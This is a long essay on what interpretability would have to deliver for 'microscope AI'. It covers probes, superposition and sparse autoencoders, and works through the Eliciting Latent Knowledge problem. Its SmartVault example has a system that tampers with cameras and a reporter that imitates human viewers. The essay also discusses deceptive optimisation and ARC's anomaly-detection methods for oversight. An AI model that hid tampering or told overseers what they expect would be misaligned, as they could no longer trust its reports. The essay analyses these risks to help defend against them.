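# What interpretability would have to achieve for microscope AI

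## What microscope AI asks of interpretability

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a machine-learning model without letting the model act. Researchers train a neural network to predict some body of data, then inspect the network to work out what it has learned about that data. People use the findings to make their own decisions. The field already trains powerful predictors, but inspecting them in this way is still an open problem for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

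Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, relays an example from Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. People use Google Translate as a tool, turning German sentences into English without learning any German. But to translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, most of which nobody wrote into it. The microscope version of Google Translate would be an interface to that knowledge. A linguist might use it to find out how the network chooses between a formal and an informal "you", and might learn a rule that no grammar book contains. This step, usually called extraction, turns what a model has learned into statements or procedures that people can use without the model.

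The idea of microscope AI predates the name. In an earlier essay on visualising what networks represent, Olah compared the process to looking through a telescope, which teaches us something about the telescope but much more about the stars. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen wrote about similar ideas, and Nick Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI". Hubinger's 2019 post, which he presents as his own interpretation of Olah, introduced the proposal to people working on AI safety as an alternative to building agents (systems that take actions in the world). Even then, Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents, and he put more hope in other uses of interpretability, especially auditing models for problems before release. "Microscope" has since taken on a second meaning. Waters (2025), in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM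 Thought*, uses it for Anthropic's tools for studying how a language model works, while the company continues to deploy the model.

People can use a model's predictions without using what it learned. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold at a superhuman level, and scientists use its predictions. But *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) classes it as a case where the discovery stays in the machine, because it has not so far given people new intuitions about folding, as the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero did for their games. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 Donald Michie called learning "ultra-strong" when the machine communicates its hypothesis to people, with success judged by whether they can then use it correctly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*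 (2025) proposes a similar test for a single concept: someone who has really learned "superhuman chess concept 23" should be able to predict whether it applies in a new position. Such tests ignore how convincing an explanation looks, which seems to me the right standard for any reader of explanations.

### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

Interpretability researchers call the list of numbers that a layer's neurons output for a given input the layer's activation. Suppose an image-captioning network has a layer of four neurons. If they output 1, 1, 0 and 0 for a photograph of a cat, the layer's activation for that photograph is the vector (1, 1, 0, 0). Real layers have thousands of neurons, so their activations are much longer lists.

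A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If photographs with cats push the toy layer towards (1, 1, 0, 0) and other photographs do not, that direction is the layer's cat feature. Features can be much more abstract. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions a combination of neurons that represented "God" in a deliberately simple 512-neuron model.

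The same post gives a small example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Three neurons make only three pairs, so nothing is gained yet, but four neurons make six pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Because the pairs share neurons, different combinations of objects can look the same. If neurons 3 and 4 mean dog, and 2 and 4 mean lamp, then a cat next to a dog produces (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a chair next to a lamp. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once. It also means that neuron 1 on its own doesn't stand for any one thing, which is a problem for Olah's 2019 suggestion that one could understand a network by patiently inspecting every neuron. Researchers now try to separate the overlapping features first, often with sparse autoencoders,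 which are networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) describes the common method, which is to collect inputs with and without a cat and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. In the toy layer, the probe could add the first two numbers and report a cat whenever the sum exceeds 1.5. This works when only one object is present, but it fails for bread on a chair, where the activation is (1, 1, 2, 0) and the probe wrongly reports a cat. A more basic limitation for microscope AI is that someone has to label the examples, so a probe can detect only concepts that somebody already has.

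A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation or a weight and observing the effect. Suppose that in the invented network, a photograph of a cat on a chair produces the activations (2, 1, 1, 0) and the caption "a cat on a chair". Subtracting the cat feature leaves (1, 0, 1, 0). If the caption becomes "a chair", the network was using the direction as labelled. If the caption still mentions the cat, the network must be getting that information from somewhere else. Schut makes this kind of check a separate stage of extraction, between locating a concept and translating it into a form that people understand.

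### Keeping the model a predictor

Microscope AI is supposed to be safe because the model only predicts. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore has developers use interpretability tools while training the predictor to verify that it is not performing any optimisation, meaning an internal search for whatever scores best on some objective. If they find any, they halt. Most of the proposals in the overview accept that an advanced model may search for good actions and try to make sure that it searches for the right ones. Microscope AI aims for a model that does no search at all, and so has no hidden objective that could turn it against the people studying it. This approach depends on two conditions.

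The first is that modelling and optimisation can be told apart in principle. Hubinger thinks this is an open question. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably runs some optimisation to do so. Consider a network that only predicts the next move in grandmaster games (the example is not his). Grandmasters mostly play good moves, so predicting them very well may require the network to search for good moves itself. Hubinger suggests excluding such queries, estimating the answers without optimisation, or finding some other way to make them safe. Excluding them would seem to make the model much less useful, since people often want to learn what would work best.

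The second condition is that, if the distinction makes sense, the available tools can detect it in time. The check would fail if a model started to optimise and became deceptive before anyone could see the optimisation. Hubinger also cites Paul Christiano's argument that deceptive optimisation might appear in the limit of perfect prediction, but that limit is uncomputable, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to predictors that anyone could build.

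A network could satisfy both conditions and still teach nobody anything, because it might be harmless and unreadable.

### A weak sense and a strong sense

The term "microscope AI" covers two rather different ambitions, and how much people need to read from a network depends on which one they have. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) uses the term for any application of interpretability to knowledge discovery. People train a network on a data set, then look inside it for predictors that it found, some of which may be new. In this weak sense, any insight from a trained network counts. The paper says that current methods already allow for versions of this, although few scientists have the necessary mix of skills in machine learning, interpretability and their own subject.

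In a recent example from medicine, *Glyph* (2026), Holland, Kumar and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to extract features from foundation models (large general-purpose networks) trained on clinical data. They interpret the features as coded clinical concepts and evaluate whether those concepts are useful for discovery. But according to *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers mostly benchmark scientific models as predictors for particular tasks, not as sources of new concepts.

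In the strong sense, developers inspect a superhuman model instead of releasing it as an agent. They keep it away from the world, and people act on what they have learned from it. This is the version that matters for safety, and it has to compete with simply using the model. Hubinger calls its ability to compete perhaps the biggest question mark over the proposal. Microscope AI will not supply fine motor control or help with decisions so small and numerous that hiring a person for each would cost too much. He is more hopeful about a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or a research director, where keeping a human in the loop costs little. People might also use the extracted knowledge to build other, safer systems for the remaining work.

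This section uses the strong sense as its standard because the weak sense is too easy to satisfy. A hospital that finds one new disease marker in a network has gained something, whatever else the network contains, and it can check the marker on patients. But that success is little evidence about whether anyone could do without deploying a superhuman model.

### Five requirements

To meet the strong standard, interpretability would have to deliver five things.

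1. Concepts people lack. If extraction returns only familiar concepts, whatever makes the model better than people stays inside it. Schut describes the target as a set difference, M − H, where M is the knowledge encoded in machines and H is human knowledge. There is some evidence that people can learn things from this region. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites work in which researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Chess is a favourable case, with fixed rules and pupils at the very edge of human skill.

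2. The reasoning that connects them. Without it people would hold a list of concepts and could not work out a new case for themselves. A linguist who knows that a translation network has a feature for politeness still needs to know what the network does with it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, have a convenient notation for this. They define a mechanism as a pair (V, f), where V contains the entities and their properties and f is the activity through which they change. The first requirement is about V and this one is about f.

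3. Coverage of what the model knows. Someone who decides on the basis of a partial account cannot tell whether the missing part would have changed the decision. Olah's picture in 2019 was a kind of reverse compilation, which turns the whole network into code that people can read. He accepted that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, and he contrasted this with interpretability work that only approximates what a network does in particular cases. Full coverage need not mean that one person understands everything. No one carries the whole kernel in their head either, but a programmer can look up any part of it.

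4. Truth about the world. A network's internals are evidence about the network in the first place, and people who act on a quirk of the network will act on a falsehood. Olah has argued that understanding a model must imply understanding the data it works on. That may be so, but data can mislead, and a network can predict data well by means that have little to do with how the data came about. Posner and colleagues point to networks that predicted the orbits of planets accurately and had not internalised Newtonian mechanics. A perfect reading of such a network would be a perfect account of the wrong physics.

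5. Known reliability at frontier scale. The largest models presumably have the most to teach, and people cannot sensibly stake important decisions on readings of them whose error rate nobody knows. Olah wanted auditing tools that do not have to "get lucky" to find a problem, and extraction needs the same. Results on small networks are not enough to establish this, since interpretability may become easier or harder as models grow. The word "known" matters as well. A method that is right nine times in ten can be useful to people who know the figure, because they can look for independent evidence before acting. To obtain the figure, though, someone has to say what a correct reading of a model would be, and for a concept that no human has, there is no answer key to compare it with.

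## Eliciting latent knowledge and the standard for a correct reading

People may be unable to check a model's answer even when it concerns an ordinary fact. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get a model to report what it knows in such cases, for example whether a diamond is still in a room. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical work, and the problem is known as ELK. A method that fails on the diamond question is unlikely to work for a concept that no human has.

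### The SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards the diamond. The AI that operates it relies on a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

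Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the raters can judge only from the footage. The footage looks the same whether a plan protects the diamond, puts a fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the search finds ways around them.

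The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This information about the tampering is the latent knowledge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no formal definition of "knowledge", but one of its informal criteria is that some feature of the network's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that the network's outputs are more accurate because of this correlation. Saying that a predictor "knows" or "believes" something need not mean more than this.

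To extract this knowledge, developers could attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in plain language. They would train it on situations people understand, such as those where a much weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope that it also answers honestly about plans nobody understands.

### Two reporters with the same training record

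To show how this hope can fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variable depends on which and probabilities for each dependence. The predictor fixes the variables for the past footage and the proposed actions, works out the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the future footage. Real networks are messier, but its authors doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

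The person who labels the training examples also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what occupies that point. The person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables by finding the diamond and reporting which of the person's values covers its location. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

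| Is the diamond in the room? | Truth | A viewer's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stop the robber at the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber leaves with it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, which can't be in the training set with a correct label because the labeller also judges from the footage. Suppose the set has 1,000 scenes like the other two (the numbers are invented) and the labeller gets all of them right. Both reporters then give the same 1,000 answers, so training on these labels can't favour either one. If the labeller gets ten scenes wrong, the direct translator scores 990. The human simulator still scores 1,000, because the labels record what a person concluded from the footage and it computes the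 same conclusions, including the ten mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues try to use better labels to rule out a reporter that imitates a human instead of reporting what the model knows. In one scheme, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and labels the result herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the watcher considers numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the watcher answers incorrectly. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, answers correctly while still relying only on human knowledge, so it would miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through physics that no human understands.

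AI assistants might teach the operator that physics. But training a network on data may take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through anything resembling science. A future AlphaFold, for example, might cost far less to train than a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then describes searching directly for the changes to a person's Bayes net that most improve its predictions. But the best net may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and a person who adopted it could then label only the footage.

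Penalties on the reporter's structure have a similar problem. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person's reasoning, so a complexity penalty seems to favour the direct translator. That may work while the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, the translation into human variables can grow too, while the model of the person stays the same size, so the penalty may end up favouring the simulator.

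ARC counts a method as broken if it fails in any plausible case, however unlikely, so none of these counterexamples shows that a real system would go wrong. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of solving the problem to that standard at perhaps 50%.

### What changes when people read the network themselves

In its pure form, microscope AI has no reporter. Researchers examine the predictor itself, which learned from footage rather than from people's answers about the footage, so its training doesn't reward it for substituting a viewer's opinion for a fact. Microscope AI also doesn't search for plans that look good. In the SmartVault, that search makes rare errors dangerous because it tends to find plans that exploit them. Without the search, nothing selects for the one scene in a thousand where a reading is wrong, so the error does less harm.

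Researchers can also intervene on the predictor, which gives them evidence that the labels don't. Suppose they have two candidates, A and B, for the predictor's variable "the diamond is there". Switching off A removes the diamond from the predicted footage when the camera works, but changes nothing when the camera shows a false picture. Switching off B never changes the footage. A therefore behaves like the diamond, and B like a forecast of what viewers will believe, since their belief depends on the footage and doesn't affect it.

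Much of this advantage disappears if the reading tool is trained on human answers. A probe for tampering learns from scenes that people labelled, so the direction it finds may represent whether a viewer would notice tampering rather than whether tampering occurred. The same can happen with a language model trained to describe activations in words.

Even without such tools, the problem that "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls ontology identification remains. This is the task of finding how the concepts in a predictor's picture of the world map onto human concepts. The paper compares it to receiving the code of our universe from the aliens who simulate it, along with the renderer that turns the code into video. Discovering the rules unaided might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. Matching the parts of the code to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match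 might be obvious once someone found it. This is more or less the hope behind microscope AI. The paper sets a higher standard, which is a description of how people would recognise the right match for any predictor, but it offers no such description.

The difficulty of matching the predictor's concepts to ours depends on how they differ. The predictor's concepts could be finer than ours, such as atoms instead of solid objects, or coarser, such as laws of sociology that don't mention individuals' beliefs. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" identifies messy cases, in which people would not recognise the parts of the predictor's model as concepts, as the main concern. The model might then have no variable for the diamond, and people might have to infer the diamond's location from a long computation.

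A match can agree with everything people already know and still be wrong. A later essay, which rereads ELK in terms of formal logic, notes that many different dictionaries can make the same list of sentences true. One of them might map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if eggs and diamonds have the same relations throughout the list. Interventions would rule out some of these dictionaries, but they would not help where two structures are alike, as with a model of the solar system that, without its labels, could pass for a model of the atom. The essay therefore suggests tracking each concept from the point in training at which it first appears, since its history may show which dictionary is right when the finished network does not.

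### How much of the model's knowledge people need

The essay also distinguishes three grades of elicitation. In the lowest, people learn only the model's beliefs that their existing words can express. In the middle grade, they learn all of the model's beliefs, including those they have no words for. The highest grade also guarantees that the beliefs are true.

Its main example is set in 1763, when nobody knew that the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The vault holds a lump of jadeite, the mineral that really matters to the owners, though they don't know it. A proposed plan would turn the lump into nephrite. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals and predicts the change. The owners ask whether the lump of jade is still in the vault.

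A lowest-grade reporter answers yes. This answer is honest in the language of 1763, but it leads the owners to approve a plan that destroys what they care about. A middle-grade reporter would teach them the distinction and then tell them about the change. If it couldn't do that, it would at least warn them that its answer leaves out details they can't understand.

The essay sketches how a reporter could produce the warning by checking its answer against the various ways people might later refine the word. If "jade" comes to mean either mineral, the answer is yes, but if it comes to mean only jadeite, the answer is no. Because the answers differ, the reporter attaches a warning. Quietly adopting the refined meaning would be worse than doing nothing. If people who call moonshine "water" lock up a bottle of it and a thief swaps it for real water, a reporter that uses the refined meaning would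 tell them that their bottle of water is still there, even though the moonshine is gone.

Even a complete account stops at what the predictor believes, which may be wrong, so the highest grade also requires checks against the world.

The lowest grade is often enough for microscope AI in the weak sense. A new disease marker, for example, may turn out to be an overlooked combination of familiar measurements. If it is a concept without a name, doctors need to understand only that concept. Because they can test it on patients, they need no guarantee about the model's other beliefs.

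In the strong sense of microscope AI, people decide without the model, so they can't use anything the reading leaves out. The warning about jade is useful to an overseer, who can refuse the plan. It is much less useful to someone who has to make the plan herself, because she learns only that she is missing something. She needs the middle grade in the form that teaches, and what she learns must be true because she will act on it.

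One can relax both demands. People use textbooks well enough even when they contain errors, and the vault's owners can ignore most of what the predictor has learned about unrelated subjects such as whales. But someone still has to judge which of the model's beliefs are relevant to a decision, which is hard to do before reading them.

ARC asks for much less. Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call narrow elicitation, meaning correct answers to questions that people can already ask and that have unambiguous answers. It does not cover explaining new concepts or revealing important events that people have no way to ask about. They think this may be enough for safety, because if people can tell whether they are safe and have room to grow wiser, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

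Their example of the flu shows how far this is from extraction. Suppose an AI bases its predictions on viruses, while its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes disease. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should report miasma, because the pattern that people attribute to miasma has a real cause. It should not report miasma if someone poisoned the guests. The authors admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, but the AI never has to mention germs. A microscope that met only this standard would produce correct statements about miasma without advancing medicine.

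### Consistency in place of labels

If human labels are the trouble, one response is to do without them. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves as truth should. The method takes a question, follows it once with "yes" and once with "no", and records the activations for both versions. A probe assigns each version a probability of being correct, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training never sees the correct answers. It adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

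[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when at least one of them is zero, so the probe can't minimize the loss by giving 0.5 to everything.

Truth isn't the only property that fits this pattern. A probe could answer "yes" whenever the question mentions an animal and "no" otherwise. For "Is a whale a fish?" it would give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. For "Is Paris in France?" it would give p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1. Both terms are zero for both questions, so the probe gets a perfect score even though both answers are wrong.

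*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency condition and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found another prominent feature instead of knowledge. The ELK report had earlier described the general problem. It suggested that a bad reporter could probably always find some way to look consistent, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

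Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested existing and new techniques on data sets they built around three realistic obstacles. The new techniques included using ensembles and combining unsupervised search with training on easy questions. Some of these sometimes did better, but no technique performed reliably well on all three obstacles. Tests on quirky models, which experimenters train to give wrong answers in known circumstances, can make the failures easier to identify.

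### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from training reporters and towards explaining the predictor. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras. ARC hopes to find an explanation of why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, and then check whether that explanation covers a new case. This would partly avoid the problem of ontology identification, because people could learn that the usual explanation had failed without translating it into their own concepts.

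The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a plan with three parts: defining an explanation mathematically, finding sufficiently specific explanations for the behaviours that matter, and deciding whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurs because of a given explanation. ARC saw the second part as the main technical risk, since there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be tractable.

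The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* replaced this with a more concrete goal. Someone who understands a network should be able to estimate its average output from the weights at least as accurately as someone who spends the same effort running it on random inputs. For example, if x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of max(x, 0) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. One can derive this without trying any values of x, while averaging over 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06.

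ARC conjectures that a derivation of this general kind can match sampling for any architecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Jacob Hilton of ARC discusses the principle in the talk *Low probability estimation*. It may offer a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It would at least give a standard for a correct reading that doesn't rely on humans to supply the right answers, because we can score an explanation by how well it predicts the network's behaviour.

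So far the main success has been with random networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies plain layered networks with random, untrained weights. Its algorithms track statistical summaries of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

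According to AIcrowd, which hosts the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest for better methods, the current ones break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the contest, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes and also uses random networks. Relying on random networks is a serious limitation for microscope AI, because they have learned nothing that could be extracted. ARC has made some progress on trained networks with two layers. In trained networks, patterns that the algorithms now ignore can become important, and ARC expects to need some form of "advice" about which ones to track.

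Nobody yet knows how to produce that advice. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer writes that, in his own view, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has mostly put off work on detecting anomalies by their mechanism, the part closest to ELK, and nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

Winer also thinks that researchers will have to watch a network while it trains. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its behavior. If a network's weights were like that, researchers could not learn how it works by inspecting the finished network. Ordinary training may never produce such weights, but a worst-case guarantee has to allow for them. Olah's original picture of microscope AI, by contrast, was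 of inspecting a finished network.

Even if ARC's methods succeeded, they would not give people the model's knowledge. ARC wants an algorithm to take the explanation as input and return an estimate, and doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. The methods could work perfectly on a successor to AlphaFold and provide excellent estimates of its behaviour without giving biologists any new ideas about protein folding. However, later researchers would have a definite explanation to translate into terms people understand.

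Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the programme rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives that less than a 50% chance. The 2021 report raises a similar worry about AlphaFold, that learning to predict might be much easier than learning to explain. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

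## Finding concepts that people have not named

A biologist who hopes to learn from a protein model can't list the concepts she lacks, so she can't label the examples that a probe would need to find them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards. Researchers who chose their probes beforehand would probably have looked for carrying, because people might do the same sums that way.

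Trying every possible label doesn't help either. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to split 100 examples into two groups. When each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit almost any of those splits perfectly, so its success is not evidence that the split matches a concept the network uses.

### Learning a dictionary without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from the activations alone. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) sets out the two assumptions behind the SAE's design. One is that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the other is superposition.

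The encoder turns an activation x, which has D numbers, into a longer list z, which has M numbers, one for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a pattern that the encoder compares with the activation. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, so each feature is either absent or present to some positive degree, which is its coefficient. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the coefficients:

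x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The b terms are offsets. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. Without this second term, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could rebuild every activation exactly from almost any set of directions, even meaningless ones. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, as in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024). Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

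Ideally the penalty would count the active features instead of adding up their coefficients, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) first states the objective that way. But a count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce by small adjustments, so the sum is used instead.

Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary and the level of sparsity. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on activations of 4,096 numbers from the language model Qwen3.5-9B, with an average of 128 features active at a time. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but gives people more to read. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on the small model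 Gemma-2-2B. The reconstruction captured 53.5% of the variance in the activations with 20 features active, and 69.9% with 160. The loss does not measure which setting comes closer to the model's own concepts.

Many variants replace the penalty with a fixed budget. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the budget across a batch of activations, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders learn when a weak score should count as zero. A Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each one to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the smaller ones to represent general concepts.

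These variants all still reconstruct the activation for one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards spelling and formatting as much as meaning. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% passed in an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. When the autoencoder instead reconstructed the average activation over a passage, 34.8% passed, still a minority. After the researchers removed telltale words such as "wait", this autoencoder also detected 66% of the cases where a text abandons one plan and tries another, while the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The choice of what to reconstruct therefore affects which concepts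 researchers can find.

### Merged, split and absorbed concepts

Sparsity isn't the same as meaning, and the penalty can favour the wrong concepts. Suppose an image network has activations of just two numbers. Red is the direction (1, 0), triangle is (0.6, 0.8), and a picture of a red triangle produces x = (2, 1). With one feature for each concept, the autoencoder can write this as

(2, 1) = 1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

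The coefficients add up to 2.5. The dictionary could instead have a single feature for red triangles that points along (2, 1). Since (2, 1) has length √5, this feature needs a coefficient of only 2.24. Both reconstructions are exact, but the merged concept has a lower penalty.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A straight path between two points is never longer than a path through a third, so merging two features that occur together always lowers the penalty unless they already point the same way. A TopK limit also encourages merging, because the merged feature takes one place instead of two. But the merged feature needs its own entry in the dictionary, so merging mostly helps when the combination is common or the dictionary has room to spare.

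The danger for microscope AI is that a concept that looks new may only be a combination of two known ones. Researchers call this problem composition. Labelled examples don't fully prevent it. Schut trained probes on synthetic images and found that the directions for "red" and "triangle" became entangled as the two properties appeared together more often.

A similar calculation explains feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Suppose cats move the activation along (1, 0), young animals along (0, 1) and old animals along (0, −1), so that kittens produce (2, 1) and old cats produce (2, −1). Describing a kitten with separate cat and young features gives a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, but a dedicated kitten feature gives a penalty of 2.24, and the same holds for old cats. A dictionary with room for both dedicated features may therefore have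 no general cat feature. With more room, it may divide kittens by colour. The number of features partly reflects the dictionary size that the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to how many concepts the model has.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but has gaps. In an example from Narayanaswamy and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S can stop responding to short ones if a narrower feature takes over those cases, while the reconstruction remains accurate. Readers can spot this gap because they know which words start with S, but with an unfamiliar concept they can't tell whether a missing case is a fault of the dictionary or part of what the concept means.

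Allowing more features to be active at once reduces absorption. Narayanaswamy and colleagues use a measure on which a higher score means less absorption, and their Gemma dictionaries scored 90.8 with 20 active features and 99.2 with 160. They also tried replacing random words in the training text with "...", so that words which usually appear together would do so less often. This raised the score from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active features but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 with 80, so the method seems to help mainly when very few features are active.

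### How much depends on the random seed

If an autoencoder's features are simply the model's concepts, they should not depend on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared between runs that started from different weights. Autoencoders trained with the sum penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

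The 30% figure may be less bad than it sounds, because features differ greatly in importance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

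An easy precaution is therefore to train several dictionaries and trust the features that recur. But researchers looking for new concepts could then miss an important one that seldom appears in the data, because its feature might be unstable. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a feature is a unit in the model. For example, every run may find the red-triangle feature because the penalty favours it whatever the seed.

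### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some instability also arises because a single feature can occupy several dimensions. In an artificial model where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, different runs found the same small region of the space for such a feature but divided it into different individual features.

Suppose a network represents the time of year by placing each date on a circle, with midwinter at (1, 0), the middle of spring at (0, 1), midsummer at (−1, 0) and the middle of autumn at (0, −1). No single direction can represent the time of year, because different dates can have the same value along it. For example, the first coordinate is zero in the middle of both spring and autumn.

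An autoencoder could cover the circle of dates with four features, one for each season. A date halfway between midwinter and mid-spring lies at about (0.71, 0.71), so it has a sparsity penalty of 1.41, the sum of the two activations. If dates are spread evenly round the circle, a second training run might learn four features rotated by 45 degrees from the first set and do equally well. No feature from one run would then closely match any feature from the other, although both sets describe the same circle.

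With more features available, the dictionary could instead use twelve, one for each month. Most dates then need little more than one active feature and incur a penalty of about 1, so the penalty favours this solution. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bhalla and colleagues that finds both patterns. In some cases a group of features together spans a curved surface (a manifold), and in others each feature covers one patch of it.

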